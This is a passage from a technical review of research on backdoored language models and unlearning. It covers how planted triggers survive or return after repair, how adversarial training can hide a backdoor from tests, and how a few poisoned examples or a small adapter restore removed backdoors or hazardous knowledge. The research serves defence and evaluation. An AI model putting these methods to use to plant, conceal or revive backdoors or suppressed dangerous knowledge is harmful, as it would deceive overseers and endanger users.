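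Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. This can happen when the search for adversarial prompts finds ones that cause the bad behavior without the real trigger. Training on those prompts teaches the model to behave well on them, but doesn't teach it to change its response to the trigger. The model then looks safer in tests but still has the backdoor.

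Later experiments have separated the effect of more training from the effect of training on a trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. The triggers were short word sequences that made a model switch language, change sentiment, change letter case or produce a fixed sentence. The experiments planted most of the backdoors through continued pretraining, which normally updates every weight, and used the same kind of training to remove them.

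As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained the models for 20 steps on clean web text, about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors survived. They then repeated the 20 steps with one trigger inserted into 1% of the texts, each time followed by the normal continuation. This was enough to suppress the targeted backdoor and often others whose triggers were not in the training text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, removing the backdoor for German also suppressed the one for French. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

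This suggests that a defender who does not know the attacker's trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train it away, in the hope that the first one goes too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this defense on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that uses software tools. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but their headline figures do not separate the two.

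Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to eliminate the first about 56% of the time. In roughly 15% of cases the first backdoor survived intact, and in 10% it survived partially. The remaining 19% are the most interesting for the question of masking. There the old trigger still worked, but it now set off the new backdoor's response. The model had kept its ability to recognize the trigger and lost only the link to the original action. (The design may encourage this, because the models learned to state that they had spotted a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared one phrase.)

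Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. When the training examples showed the model completing the user's task, the original attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the examples showed the model acknowledging the trigger and refusing, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18. Huang and colleagues call such backdoors "erased", but a low attack success rate is a looser standard than matching a model that never had the backdoor. In one example they examined internally, they still found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers after the model had returned to normal answers.

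### Bringing a removed backdoor back

A relearning test is a stricter check of a repair because it measures how easily the backdoor returns with further training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports such a test of its method, which deletes suspect directions from the weights. The experiment fine-tuned repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by pruning, which removes suspect parts of the network, regained high attack success rates with as few as 50 examples. The rate rose much more slowly after direction removal. This favors direction removal over pruning, but the comparison did not include a model that had never had the backdoor, so we cannot tell how much faster, if at all, the repaired models relearned it than a clean model would have learned it.

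Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, included that control. They also trained their backdoor into a rank-8 adapter on a clean base model, mostly Qwen2.5-0.5B, whereas Luong and Chen's was in the frozen weights. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger is in the same situation. The planting, the repair and the attempt at recovery were all low-rank.

The adapter learned from 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, whose trigger made the model answer with a malicious command. To repair it, Fu and Gao ran 12 instructions with and without extra text at the end and recorded how the extra text changed the adapter's output in each matrix. They took the dominant direction of that change, u, and replaced B with

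B' = (I − uuᵀ)B,

so that the adapter could no longer write anything along u. The edit takes about five seconds and requires no training. It reduced the attack success rate, averaged over 20 endings that included the trigger, from 60.4% to 0%. Rounding the edited B to as few as 2 bits did not bring the backdoor back, so the repair also passed a compression test.

For the relearning test, Fu and Gao merged the edited adapter into the base model, attached a new rank-8 adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch (a single pass through the examples), the attack success rate was back to 100%. With most of the other repairs they tried, including pruning and several recent projection methods, the rate also returned to between 91.7% and 100%. The table compares their own edits with two models that never had the backdoor.

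| Starting model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
| Adapter after the deeper edit | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Deeper edit plus harmless directions | 0% | 25.0% | 2.646 |

The clean base model had no backdoor to recover, yet it also reached 100% by the second epoch, because five examples are enough to teach this backdoor from nothing. Measuring only at the second epoch would therefore have suggested a hidden backdoor in a model that never had one. Only the first-epoch results distinguish masking from new learning. At that point, the previously backdoored model had reached 100%, compared with 0% for the clean base model, and its loss was less than a fifth as large.

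These figures come from 12 test prompts and one random seed, so each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points. Fu and Gao repeated the main comparison with 50 prompts and three seeds, using an adapter with three different triggers. The success rates after one epoch were again 100% and 0%. The losses were closer, at 1.649 and 2.266, so the size of the head start varies between adapters.

The adapter trained only on harmless examples is arguably a better control than the base model, because the edited adapter had also had some harmless training. The harmless adapter reached just 41.7% after two epochs, so the second epoch is informative after all when measured against this control. The match isn't exact, though, since the harmless adapter's weight changes were more than twice as large overall as the poisoned adapter's.

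### What the deeper edit achieves

The one-direction edit failed the relearning test because the adapter used more than one direction to respond to the trigger. The edit left 58.3% of that response, measured by its norm. This was too little to produce the malicious command but enough to make the behavior easy to relearn.

Fu and Gao tested this explanation by altering the poisoned adapter. When they set B to zero, which amounts to deleting the adapter, the head start disappeared. Attack success after one epoch was 0%, and the loss was 2.266, almost exactly that of the clean base model. Scrambling the adapter's directions without changing its size had much the same effect. When they added enough random noise to more than double the adapter's size, the backdoor still returned in one epoch. The head start therefore depends on particular directions in the weights rather than on the adapter's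 size.

They then removed directions one at a time, from both the input and output sides of the adapter. As the remaining response to the trigger shrank, the backdoor took longer to return:

| Rounds of removal | Trigger response remaining | Attack success after 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% |

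All six models showed 100% attack success after the second epoch. Every version had passed the ordinary trigger test, and the relearning test measured how much of the backdoor each retained. In this experiment, masking and erasure look like two ends of a scale.

The deeper edit removes six of the adapter's eight directions on both sides in one pass. In the larger test, with 50 prompts and three seeds, its attack success rate stayed at 0% after one epoch, indistinguishable from the clean base model's. Its loss was still lower than the base model's (1.981 versus 2.270), so a small head start seems to remain.

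This is close to erasure, but also close to deleting the adapter. The edit leaves at most two of eight directions and removes about two thirds of B by norm. Fu and Gao measured perplexity (lower is better) on good reference answers. The model scored 24.11 with the deeply edited adapter and 24.59 with no adapter, so little of the useful training appears to have survived. The one-direction edit did hardly better, at 23.33.

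A rank-8 adapter has few dimensions in which to keep skills separate, which is part of the problem. Fu and Gao found that the main direction for the trigger overlapped heavily with the main direction for clean inputs. As a result, NEEDLE, a method designed to protect the clean direction, left the attack success rate at 27.5% even before relearning. Fu and Gao's own edit can instead remove too much, because it tends to find whichever direction the adapter uses most strongly, whether or not that direction is related to a backdoor. When they applied it to a harmless adapter trained to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

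To recover some usefulness, Fu and Gao filled the six empty directions with directions from a harmless adapter. Perplexity fell to 6.54, and attack success after two epochs fell to 25%, or 43.3% in the larger test. The harmless adapter alone scored about the same in the larger test, at 42%, so the added directions seem to make the backdoor harder to learn whether or not the model has learned it before. By the third epoch, attack success was 100% again.

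The results also vary between models. The deeper edit again prevented the backdoor from returning in the first epoch on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on InternLM2.5-1.8B attack success still returned to 100%. The one-direction edit failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, lowering average attack success only from 17.5% to 16.2%. The backdoor in that model was spread across all eight directions of the adapter, and Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its size before the original trigger stopped working.

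## Experiments that unlearn knowledge and then try to bring it back

Facts that a model learned in its original training are harder to trace than a planted backdoor. The model may have learned the same fact from many texts, no single trigger brings it out, and nobody has a copy of the model from just before it learned the fact. To check whether unlearning has removed such a fact, researchers mostly use relearning tests, which try to bring it back.

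In many of these experiments, both unlearning and retraining could change every weight. Others used low-rank adapters for at least one of the two steps. Some papers recommend adapters for unlearning but check the result with easier tests.

### Three ways to train a model to forget

Ordinary training raises π(x), the probability that the model gives to a training text x. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. It minimizes

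L_GA = average of log π(x) over the forget set.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, because the log-probability it lowers, log π(x), has no lower limit. Abitante and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone, with full fine-tuning, on a Llama-2-7B model that could recite the Harry Potter books. The recitation score fell from 99.7 to 0, but the score on related questions that the model should still have answered also fell, from 69.6 to 0.

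Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It minimizes

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log sigmoid(−β log(π(x)/π_ref(x))),

where π_ref(x) is the probability before unlearning, β is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In effect, NPO performs gradient ascent but multiplies each text's influence by 2 × sigmoid(β log(π(x)/π_ref(x))). At the start the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1. With β at 0.1, the value Abitante and colleagues chose, the multiplier is down to about 0.013 once log π(x) has fallen by 50, so the text has almost no further effect.

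Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network instead of on its output. If h(t) is the list of numbers that represents token t at a chosen layer, RMU minimizes

L_RMU = average of Σ‖h(t) − c·u‖², summed over the tokens of each text,

where u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the target lies. Training pulls the representation of every forget-set token toward the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little to work with.

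Engineers usually add a second term that penalizes changes on the retain set, the data on which the model must keep its performance. They can minimize any of these losses with full fine-tuning or an adapter.

None of the losses measures how far the model is from one that never learned the material. Gradient ascent and NPO can push a text's probability below what a model that had never seen it would assign. RMU trains toward internal states that nothing in such a model's training would lead it to produce.

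### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A common problem with relearning tests is that the retraining may teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They divided the facts into a large set T and a small set V, made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on T alone, and tested it on V.

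If the model can answer the V questions after retraining on T, the answers cannot have come from T. They must still have been in the weights, and the unlearning had only stopped the model from giving them. Retraining on T can undo this because the same unlearning run suppressed both sets. As the model learns to answer the T questions again, it may also lose its general tendency not to output such facts.

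Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning contain no information about it. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. One of their examples is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different from those left after unlearning 1948. Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a proxy.

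They tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. T had 628 questions and V had 157. For unlearning they used RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They scored the outcome by

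recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

When they limited the loss of accuracy on retained material to 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 61.6%. Complete erasure would still give a recovery rate of about 36% in this example, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

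Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. With RMU on the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought most of the dates back. The need to protect other abilities was therefore not what kept RMU from removing them. (The retraining used learning rates of at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which are typical of full fine-tuning and far below the usual rates for LoRA.)

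The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the experiment. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a recovery rate under 35% is close to what erasure would produce.

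Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result gives some hope of erasing a habit learned through fine-tuning. It also gives reason to distrust unlearning methods tested only on invented facts.

Deeb and Roger checked the test on a model whose knowledge they knew was masked. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that stored the facts did not change. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore detect masking that hides some facts but not very similar ones.

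This test could still miss a mask that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on T might then uncover only the facts in T. The test also does not suit skills such as programming, because practicing one part of a skill tends to improve the rest.

### Which changes retraining reverses

Xiao and colleagues, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the T and V design to study why facts return so easily. They recorded internal activity in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the forget set, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which that activity varied most. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly shifted activity along these components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that shift. Unlearning caused smaller changes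 along the many directions with little variation, and retraining reversed a smaller share of them.

They explain the difference with a simplified model in which small weight changes have proportional effects on the representations. They also assume that the retraining data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. The share of the shift that retraining reverses along a given direction is then about

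1 − exp(−cσ²T_r),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T_r is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.1 and the attacker trains for 30 steps. Along a direction with variance 1, retraining reverses 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, of the shift. Along a direction with variance 0.01 it reverses only 3%, and reaching 95% would take 3,000 steps.

Another argument in the paper is that even a very long attack may not restore the low-variance directions. These directions mostly carry details specific to single texts, so when the attacker trains on a batch of other texts, those texts' effects along such a direction tend to average out.

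Xiao and colleagues therefore tried to make unlearning act on the low-variance directions. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the main directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. It worked best when combined with two existing techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward part of each layer to produce outputs that no longer point the same way as the originals. CIR filters common directions out of the weight updates. The table shows results on WMDP-Cyber, a set of four-choice questions about cyberattacks, after unlearning with full fine-tuning. SAM, in the last row, is a training technique for finding weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

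| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy on V after retraining on T | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not tested | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

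All three standard methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, but retraining the model on T reversed nearly all of that drop. RMU also did the most damage to general knowledge. The combination with MCU ended at 31.6%, so by this measure most of the knowledge stayed hidden or gone. SAM did better in this table, ending at 28.5%, but MCU beat it on the biology questions (26.4% against 31.4%) and on historical dates (30.9% against 36.9%). V contains only about 41 of the cyber set's 203 questions, so a three-point gap between two methods does not mean much.

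The original model's score of 57.6% is an imperfect baseline because it was measured before any retraining. On the biology questions, the model scored 69.0% after gradient ascent and retraining, higher than the original model's 64.0%. Retraining on T seems to have made the model better at such questions in general. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the original model too.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at MCU's weak point, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on T. The attack raised accuracy on V from 25.2% to 58.6% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent alone, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when gradient ascent was combined with MCU. The attack requires the original model, so a real attacker would have no need for it, but it is a hard diagnostic test.

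It is less clear that MCU erases anything. The formula concerns how slowly a change reverses, and a change that only masks knowledge could also take 3,000 steps to reverse. The test may also miss masking, because MCU puts its changes in directions that differ from text to text, which is close to the case that Deeb and Roger thought their method might not catch. If MCU hides each fact separately, retraining on T would not uncover the facts in V, even if they were all still there. A relearning test on the V facts themselves, with a never-learned control, would help distinguish erasure from masking.

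Xiao and colleagues also ran a narrower analysis than their main one, using LoRA at ranks 8 to 64. The main directions again changed and recovered the most, for all four unlearning losses they tried. But they give no accuracy figures for this analysis and do not specify whether the retraining was also low-rank, so it does not show that a fact unlearned with an adapter returns as fully, or as fast, as one unlearned with full fine-tuning.

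### Why harmless text can bring a fact back

An attacker who retrains on T uses facts from the forget set. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes would normally use other data, but this can still restore what the model was supposed to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similarity in sentence form between the new data and the forgotten data matters more than a shared topic, which has been a common explanation.

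Their main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a Llama-2-7B chat model already fine-tuned on all of them and unlearned 10 authors with rank-8 adapters. The target questions gave a few details about an author and asked for the name. One was about an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, whose name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Yoon and colleagues then retrained the model on one of two datasets:

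- Same topic: other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- Same form: questions asking for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei.

Retraining on the same-form data recovered more of the forgotten names than retraining on the same-topic data under all three unlearning methods, even though only the same-topic data contained those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, same-topic retraining recovered none of the names, while same-form retraining recovered some within a few steps.

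This experiment did have a never-learned control, a model trained only on the other 190 authors. It gave none of the 10 names at any point in the retraining, with either dataset. The names that returned in the unlearned model must therefore have survived in its weights, which makes this a fairly pure case of masking. Here the adapter was used to unlearn facts that came from fine-tuning, the case in which Deeb and Roger had seen encouraging results. Their birthday experiment used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining, and retraining in a format closer to the unlearning text might have recovered more.

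To explain the effect, Yoon and colleagues measured the model's loss separately on the two parts of a TOFU answer: a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the loss rose more on the stock phrase than on the name, because the phrase appeared in many of the answers and unlearning each one raised its loss further. Once retraining on other authors had restored the phrase, the model could go on to produce the name.

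Earlier evidence that topic matters came from the BLUR benchmark, which compared retraining texts that were closely, loosely or not at all related to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the datasets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, restored about as much as descriptions of the character. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model relearns the facts from the retraining data.

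To fix this, they had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single phrase could absorb most of the change. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, the names did not come back during retraining. The model also retained more of what it was meant to keep, scoring 0.41 for answers about the other authors, compared with 0.10 before. In this test, the result matches the never-learned control, but the scoring counts an answer only if it contains the full name, so a model that had recovered half of the name would also score zero.

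Yoon and colleagues also compared low-rank with full retraining, starting from models that had unlearned with full fine-tuning. LoRA brought the names back faster and more completely than full retraining did. They attribute this to the small number of parameters that LoRA changes. However, the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 50 times the 2 × 10⁻⁶ used in the full runs. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, so the choice is reasonable, but the experiment cannot show whether low rank itself speeds up recovery.

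This result does show that training a small adapter is enough to undo unlearning done with full fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger mention a similar weakness in tampering attack resistance, a defense meant to keep a model from relearning harmful material. Its developers found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Someone who wants to restore lost knowledge therefore doesn't need the computing power for full fine-tuning.

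### The case for unlearning with adapters

Supporters of low-rank unlearning mostly argue that it is cheaper and does less damage to other abilities. *LUNE* makes this case, and adds that adapters can unlearn as well as full fine-tuning. The method trains an adapter on false answers to questions about the target facts, for instance that the capital of France is Lyon. (The paper describes its loss as making the training answers less likely. As written, the loss makes them more likely, which is what training on false answers requires.)

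Training a model to answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France is close to the wrong-answer method in Deeb and Roger's experiment, which left at least 88% of the original accuracy recoverable for facts from the original training. Their version most likely used full updates, so the figure may not carry over to low-rank fine-tuning. But a model trained this way still differs from one that never learned the capital of France, which would have no special preference for Lyon.

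*LUNE* reports results for ranks from 2 to 32 on four benchmarks with 7-billion-parameter models. Unlearning success and general ability both improved up to rank 16 and then leveled off. The paper measures success as the share of questions to which the model no longer gives the original answer, so the experiment shows what rank is needed to change the answers. Removing the underlying knowledge may take a higher rank, which this measure would not detect.

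At rank 16 the method did better than full fine-tuning on every reported measure. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people and facts, the figures were:

| Measure | *LUNE* | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that no longer get the original answer | 88.5% | 85.1% |
| Paraphrased questions that do not bring it back | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| General ability kept | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy of membership inference | 18.8% | 27.8% |

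*LUNE* tests robustness with paraphrased questions. These are ordinary prompts, near the easy end of the scale, and about one in five still brought out the original answer. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a given text. *LUNE* counts lower attack accuracy as better. But if half of the texts came from the training data, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an attacker who reversed every guess would turn an accuracy of 18.8% into 81.2%. The best possible result would then be 50%, and an accuracy far below that may mean the model treats the unlearned texts in an unusual way. *LUNE* does not include a relearning test.

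*LUNE*'s lead over an older method that also trains on negative examples probably comes from something other than low rank, such as the way it generates and varies its false answers. *LUNE* reports an additional experiment that ran the older method with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, keeping the data and other settings the same. Full fine-tuning did slightly better on all four benchmarks and all four measures. On RWKU, for example, it changed the answer to 85.0% of the questions, compared with 83.7% for LoRA. The conference version of *LUNE*, published in July 2026, describes the updates as "reversible" and presents this as an advantage, since the original model remains available. For someone who needs the knowledge gone, that reversibility is a reason to merge the adapter and keep the old weights away from users.

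Abitante and colleagues favor adapters for a different reason, the resistance to compression described earlier. They trained their adapters at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more, while full-parameter unlearning typically uses rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

In one of their experiments, a model unlearned with LoRA seems to have learned to avoid questions about the Harry Potter books. They unlearned the books using gradient ascent and a term that kept the model's answers on retained text close to the original model's. Full fine-tuning left a score of 34.6 on questions about the books. LoRA brought it to 0 with the same general performance, and it stayed at 0 after compression. A score of exactly 0 is suspicious because the retain set consisted of articles about Harry Potter from a fan encyclopedia, and a model trained on those articles but never on the books should still get some of the answers at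 least partly right.

The method worked less well when Abitante and colleagues applied it to BBC news articles. Unlearning lowered the LoRA model's score for reciting them only from 56.9 to 52.3, so compression had very little forgetting to undo.

Resistance to compression and resistance to retraining may depend on different properties of the update. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the effect of compression to sharp directions specific to the forget set, along which a small rounding error changes the loss a lot. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining mostly restores directions of high variance, which many texts share. If both findings hold more generally, an adapter could make a change large enough to survive rounding and still leave the facts easy to recover by retraining. Abitante and colleagues did not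 retrain their models, so their results do not rule this out.

### Similar scores, different changes

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined what low-rank unlearning changes when behavioral scores are similar. They ran 12 methods in a LoRA-based setup on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated how strongly each weight affects the model's loss on the forget set, on material from the same field that the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia, then compared the estimates from before and after unlearning.

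On the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, three of the methods changed Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity to the forget set by less than 0.1%. Ataee and Triantafillou classify these methods as having essentially no effect inside the model. Such a small change seems unlikely to have erased knowledge as broad as what WMDP covers, though it might be enough to remove a few memorized sentences.

RMU changed the sensitivity by 7.1% on the forget set and by 6.0% on related material that the model should have kept, and the difference between the two is within the margin of error. On Wikipedia text, the sensitivity changed by only 0.2%. RMU's effect was therefore specific to the right field, but not clearly to the hazardous part of it. RMU also raised the model's perplexity about 10,000-fold on the forget set and about 100-fold on the related material.

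A model never trained on the subject would predict these texts less well, but it could still predict the grammar and the common words. A 10,000-fold increase means that the adapter disrupted the model's processing of the text as a whole. That fits RMU's training objective, which pushes every token of the forget set toward the same random point. It also fits how easily retraining restored the answers in the full fine-tuning experiments, because a model can recover from a general disruption without relearning any of the individual facts. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that their measure detects a change in the model but does not prove that the knowledge is gone. In one case they review, a single step of fine-tuning restored supposedly forgotten knowledge.

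## Comparisons with models that never learned the behavior

Even a model that never learned a behavior can pick it up quickly, as Fu and Gao's clean model did. The return of a behavior after retraining is therefore a sign of masking only if the model regains it sooner, or from less evidence, than a control that never learned it would acquire it.

A simple way to express the head start is

savings = 1 − (steps to recover) / (steps to learn afresh),

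where the first count is for the fixed model, the second is for the control, and both models must reach the same level of the behavior. If the fixed model needs 10 steps and the control needs 200, savings are 1 − 10/200 = 0.95, which is strong evidence of masking. If the fixed model needs 180 steps, savings are 0.10, close to the zero that erasure would give. Savings can also be negative. A fixed model that needs 250 steps scores −0.25, perhaps because the fix damaged it.

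Savings measure a reduction in training time, which need not track how much of the behavior survives in the weights. Savings of 0.95 therefore do not mean that 95% of the behavior survives. Zhou (2026) points out in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* that psychologists have long used the same idea to detect memories that recall tests miss.

Counting steps requires a threshold for "recovered". *Lost but not erased* (2026) retrains speech models on a language they have forgotten, checks performance every 100 steps, and interpolates to find when a model passes a chosen accuracy. Most studies of unlearning instead give both models the same retraining and compare how much of the behavior each shows afterward.

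### What the savings depend on

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide enough detail to calculate savings. They made Llama-3.2-1B unlearn a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. Their control was a model trained only on the other authors. They then retrained every model on the forget set and the retain set. The table gives extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly. A score of 0.4 means it needs the first 60%. FRP, Chen and colleagues' own method, sets selected weights to zero.

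| Model | Before retraining | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-learned control | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| FRP | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.752 |

The control takes 10 epochs to reach 0.365. By interpolation, NPO reaches it in about 4.5 epochs and FRP in about 5.5, so their savings are roughly 0.55 and 0.45. RMU needs less than one epoch, so its savings are above 0.9, although it had the lowest score before retraining. A savings figure is hard to interpret without its threshold, because at a threshold of 0.126, which the control reaches after five epochs, savings rise to about 0.84 for NPO and 0.77 for FRP.

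The learning rate matters even more, because only intermediate rates revealed the difference between RMU and the control. After one epoch at 10⁻⁵, RMU scored 0.461 and the control 0.068. At half that rate the scores were 0.047 and 0.062, so RMU's erasure looked complete. At 10⁻⁴ they were 0.134 and 0.109, because the retraining was damaging every model's general ability.

The choice of data had a similar effect. One epoch on the retain set alone left RMU at 0.039, and one epoch on the forget set alone left it at 0.038. Only the combination brought the answers back. (The forget set was a tenth of the data, so an epoch on it alone also had far fewer steps.)

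The rank of the retraining should matter too. A rank-16 adapter can cancel a rank-16 mask, but teaching the same behavior to the control may take a higher rank, so low-rank retraining could show larger savings than full retraining of the same two models. Yoon and colleagues saw faster recovery with LoRA, which is consistent with this, but their learning rates also differed. At a minimum, the control has to get the same rank and learning rate as the fixed model.

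A good control must also have seen similar training data without learning the behavior. A model that once learned a fact about an invented person has also seen the person's name, the possible answers and the form of the question, and any of these might speed up relearning. Zhou separated these effects by fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts. For each fact, one model learned the correct answer, another saw the same names and answers without the connection between them, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. The models then trained on a stream of new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones.

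Models that had previously learned the correct answer needed about 18% fewer updates to relearn it, a savings of about 0.18. Models that had learned a wrong answer had no detectable head start, which suggests that the benefit came from the fact itself and not from practice with the question. Forgetting was incomplete, and the models that had learned the facts still slightly favored the right answers before retraining, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. An attempt to force deeper forgetting made the models nearly match, but only by breaking all of them, so a match with the control is weak evidence of erasure if the models no longer work.

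### Matching the control's answers but not its weights

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train an exact control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labeled pictures, and then tried to make it unlearn 500 pictures of airplanes. For the control, they trained the same kind of network from scratch without those pictures.

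The control recognized nearly all pictures of typical airplanes even though it had never seen them, so there was nothing for unlearning to achieve. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore focused on unusual airplanes, of which the control recognized just under 50%.

Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on these pictures to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for 10 epochs on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several methods, while the control stayed near 50%. This retraining could not have taught the models those particular pictures, so the result is about as clear evidence of masking as a relearning test can give. All of the training could update every weight in the network, so low rank did not cause the masking.

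A membership inference test would not have detected the problem. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, an attacker could tell forgotten pictures from unseen ones 51.6% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the control, and both figures are close to chance.

Results from other data are less uniform. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators with 20 examples of the forgotten category and reports that on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the control did. The pattern differed sharply on other datasets, and each figure comes from a single run.

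Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether these methods failed because they only roughly imitated the control. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities on both languages, until the remaining difference was close to zero.

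When both models were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster than the control. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Even fine-tuning that gets the outputs almost exactly right can therefore leave weights that let a model relearn the behavior much faster than one that never learned it. This is a problem for any fix whose training objective depends only on outputs, whatever its rank.

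How quickly a copy learns Korean seems to depend on its starting weights. Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the same control, and this copy learned Korean about as slowly as the control. Both copies had the same target and ended with nearly the same outputs, but only one had started from weights trained on Korean.

Some theoretical work helps explain why fine-tuning leaves so much of what a model learned in place. In *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2025) analyzed linear regression and showed that a model can fit the retained data perfectly while the forgotten data still influence its weights. Once the loss on the retained data is zero, further training on that data does not push the weights to lose that influence.

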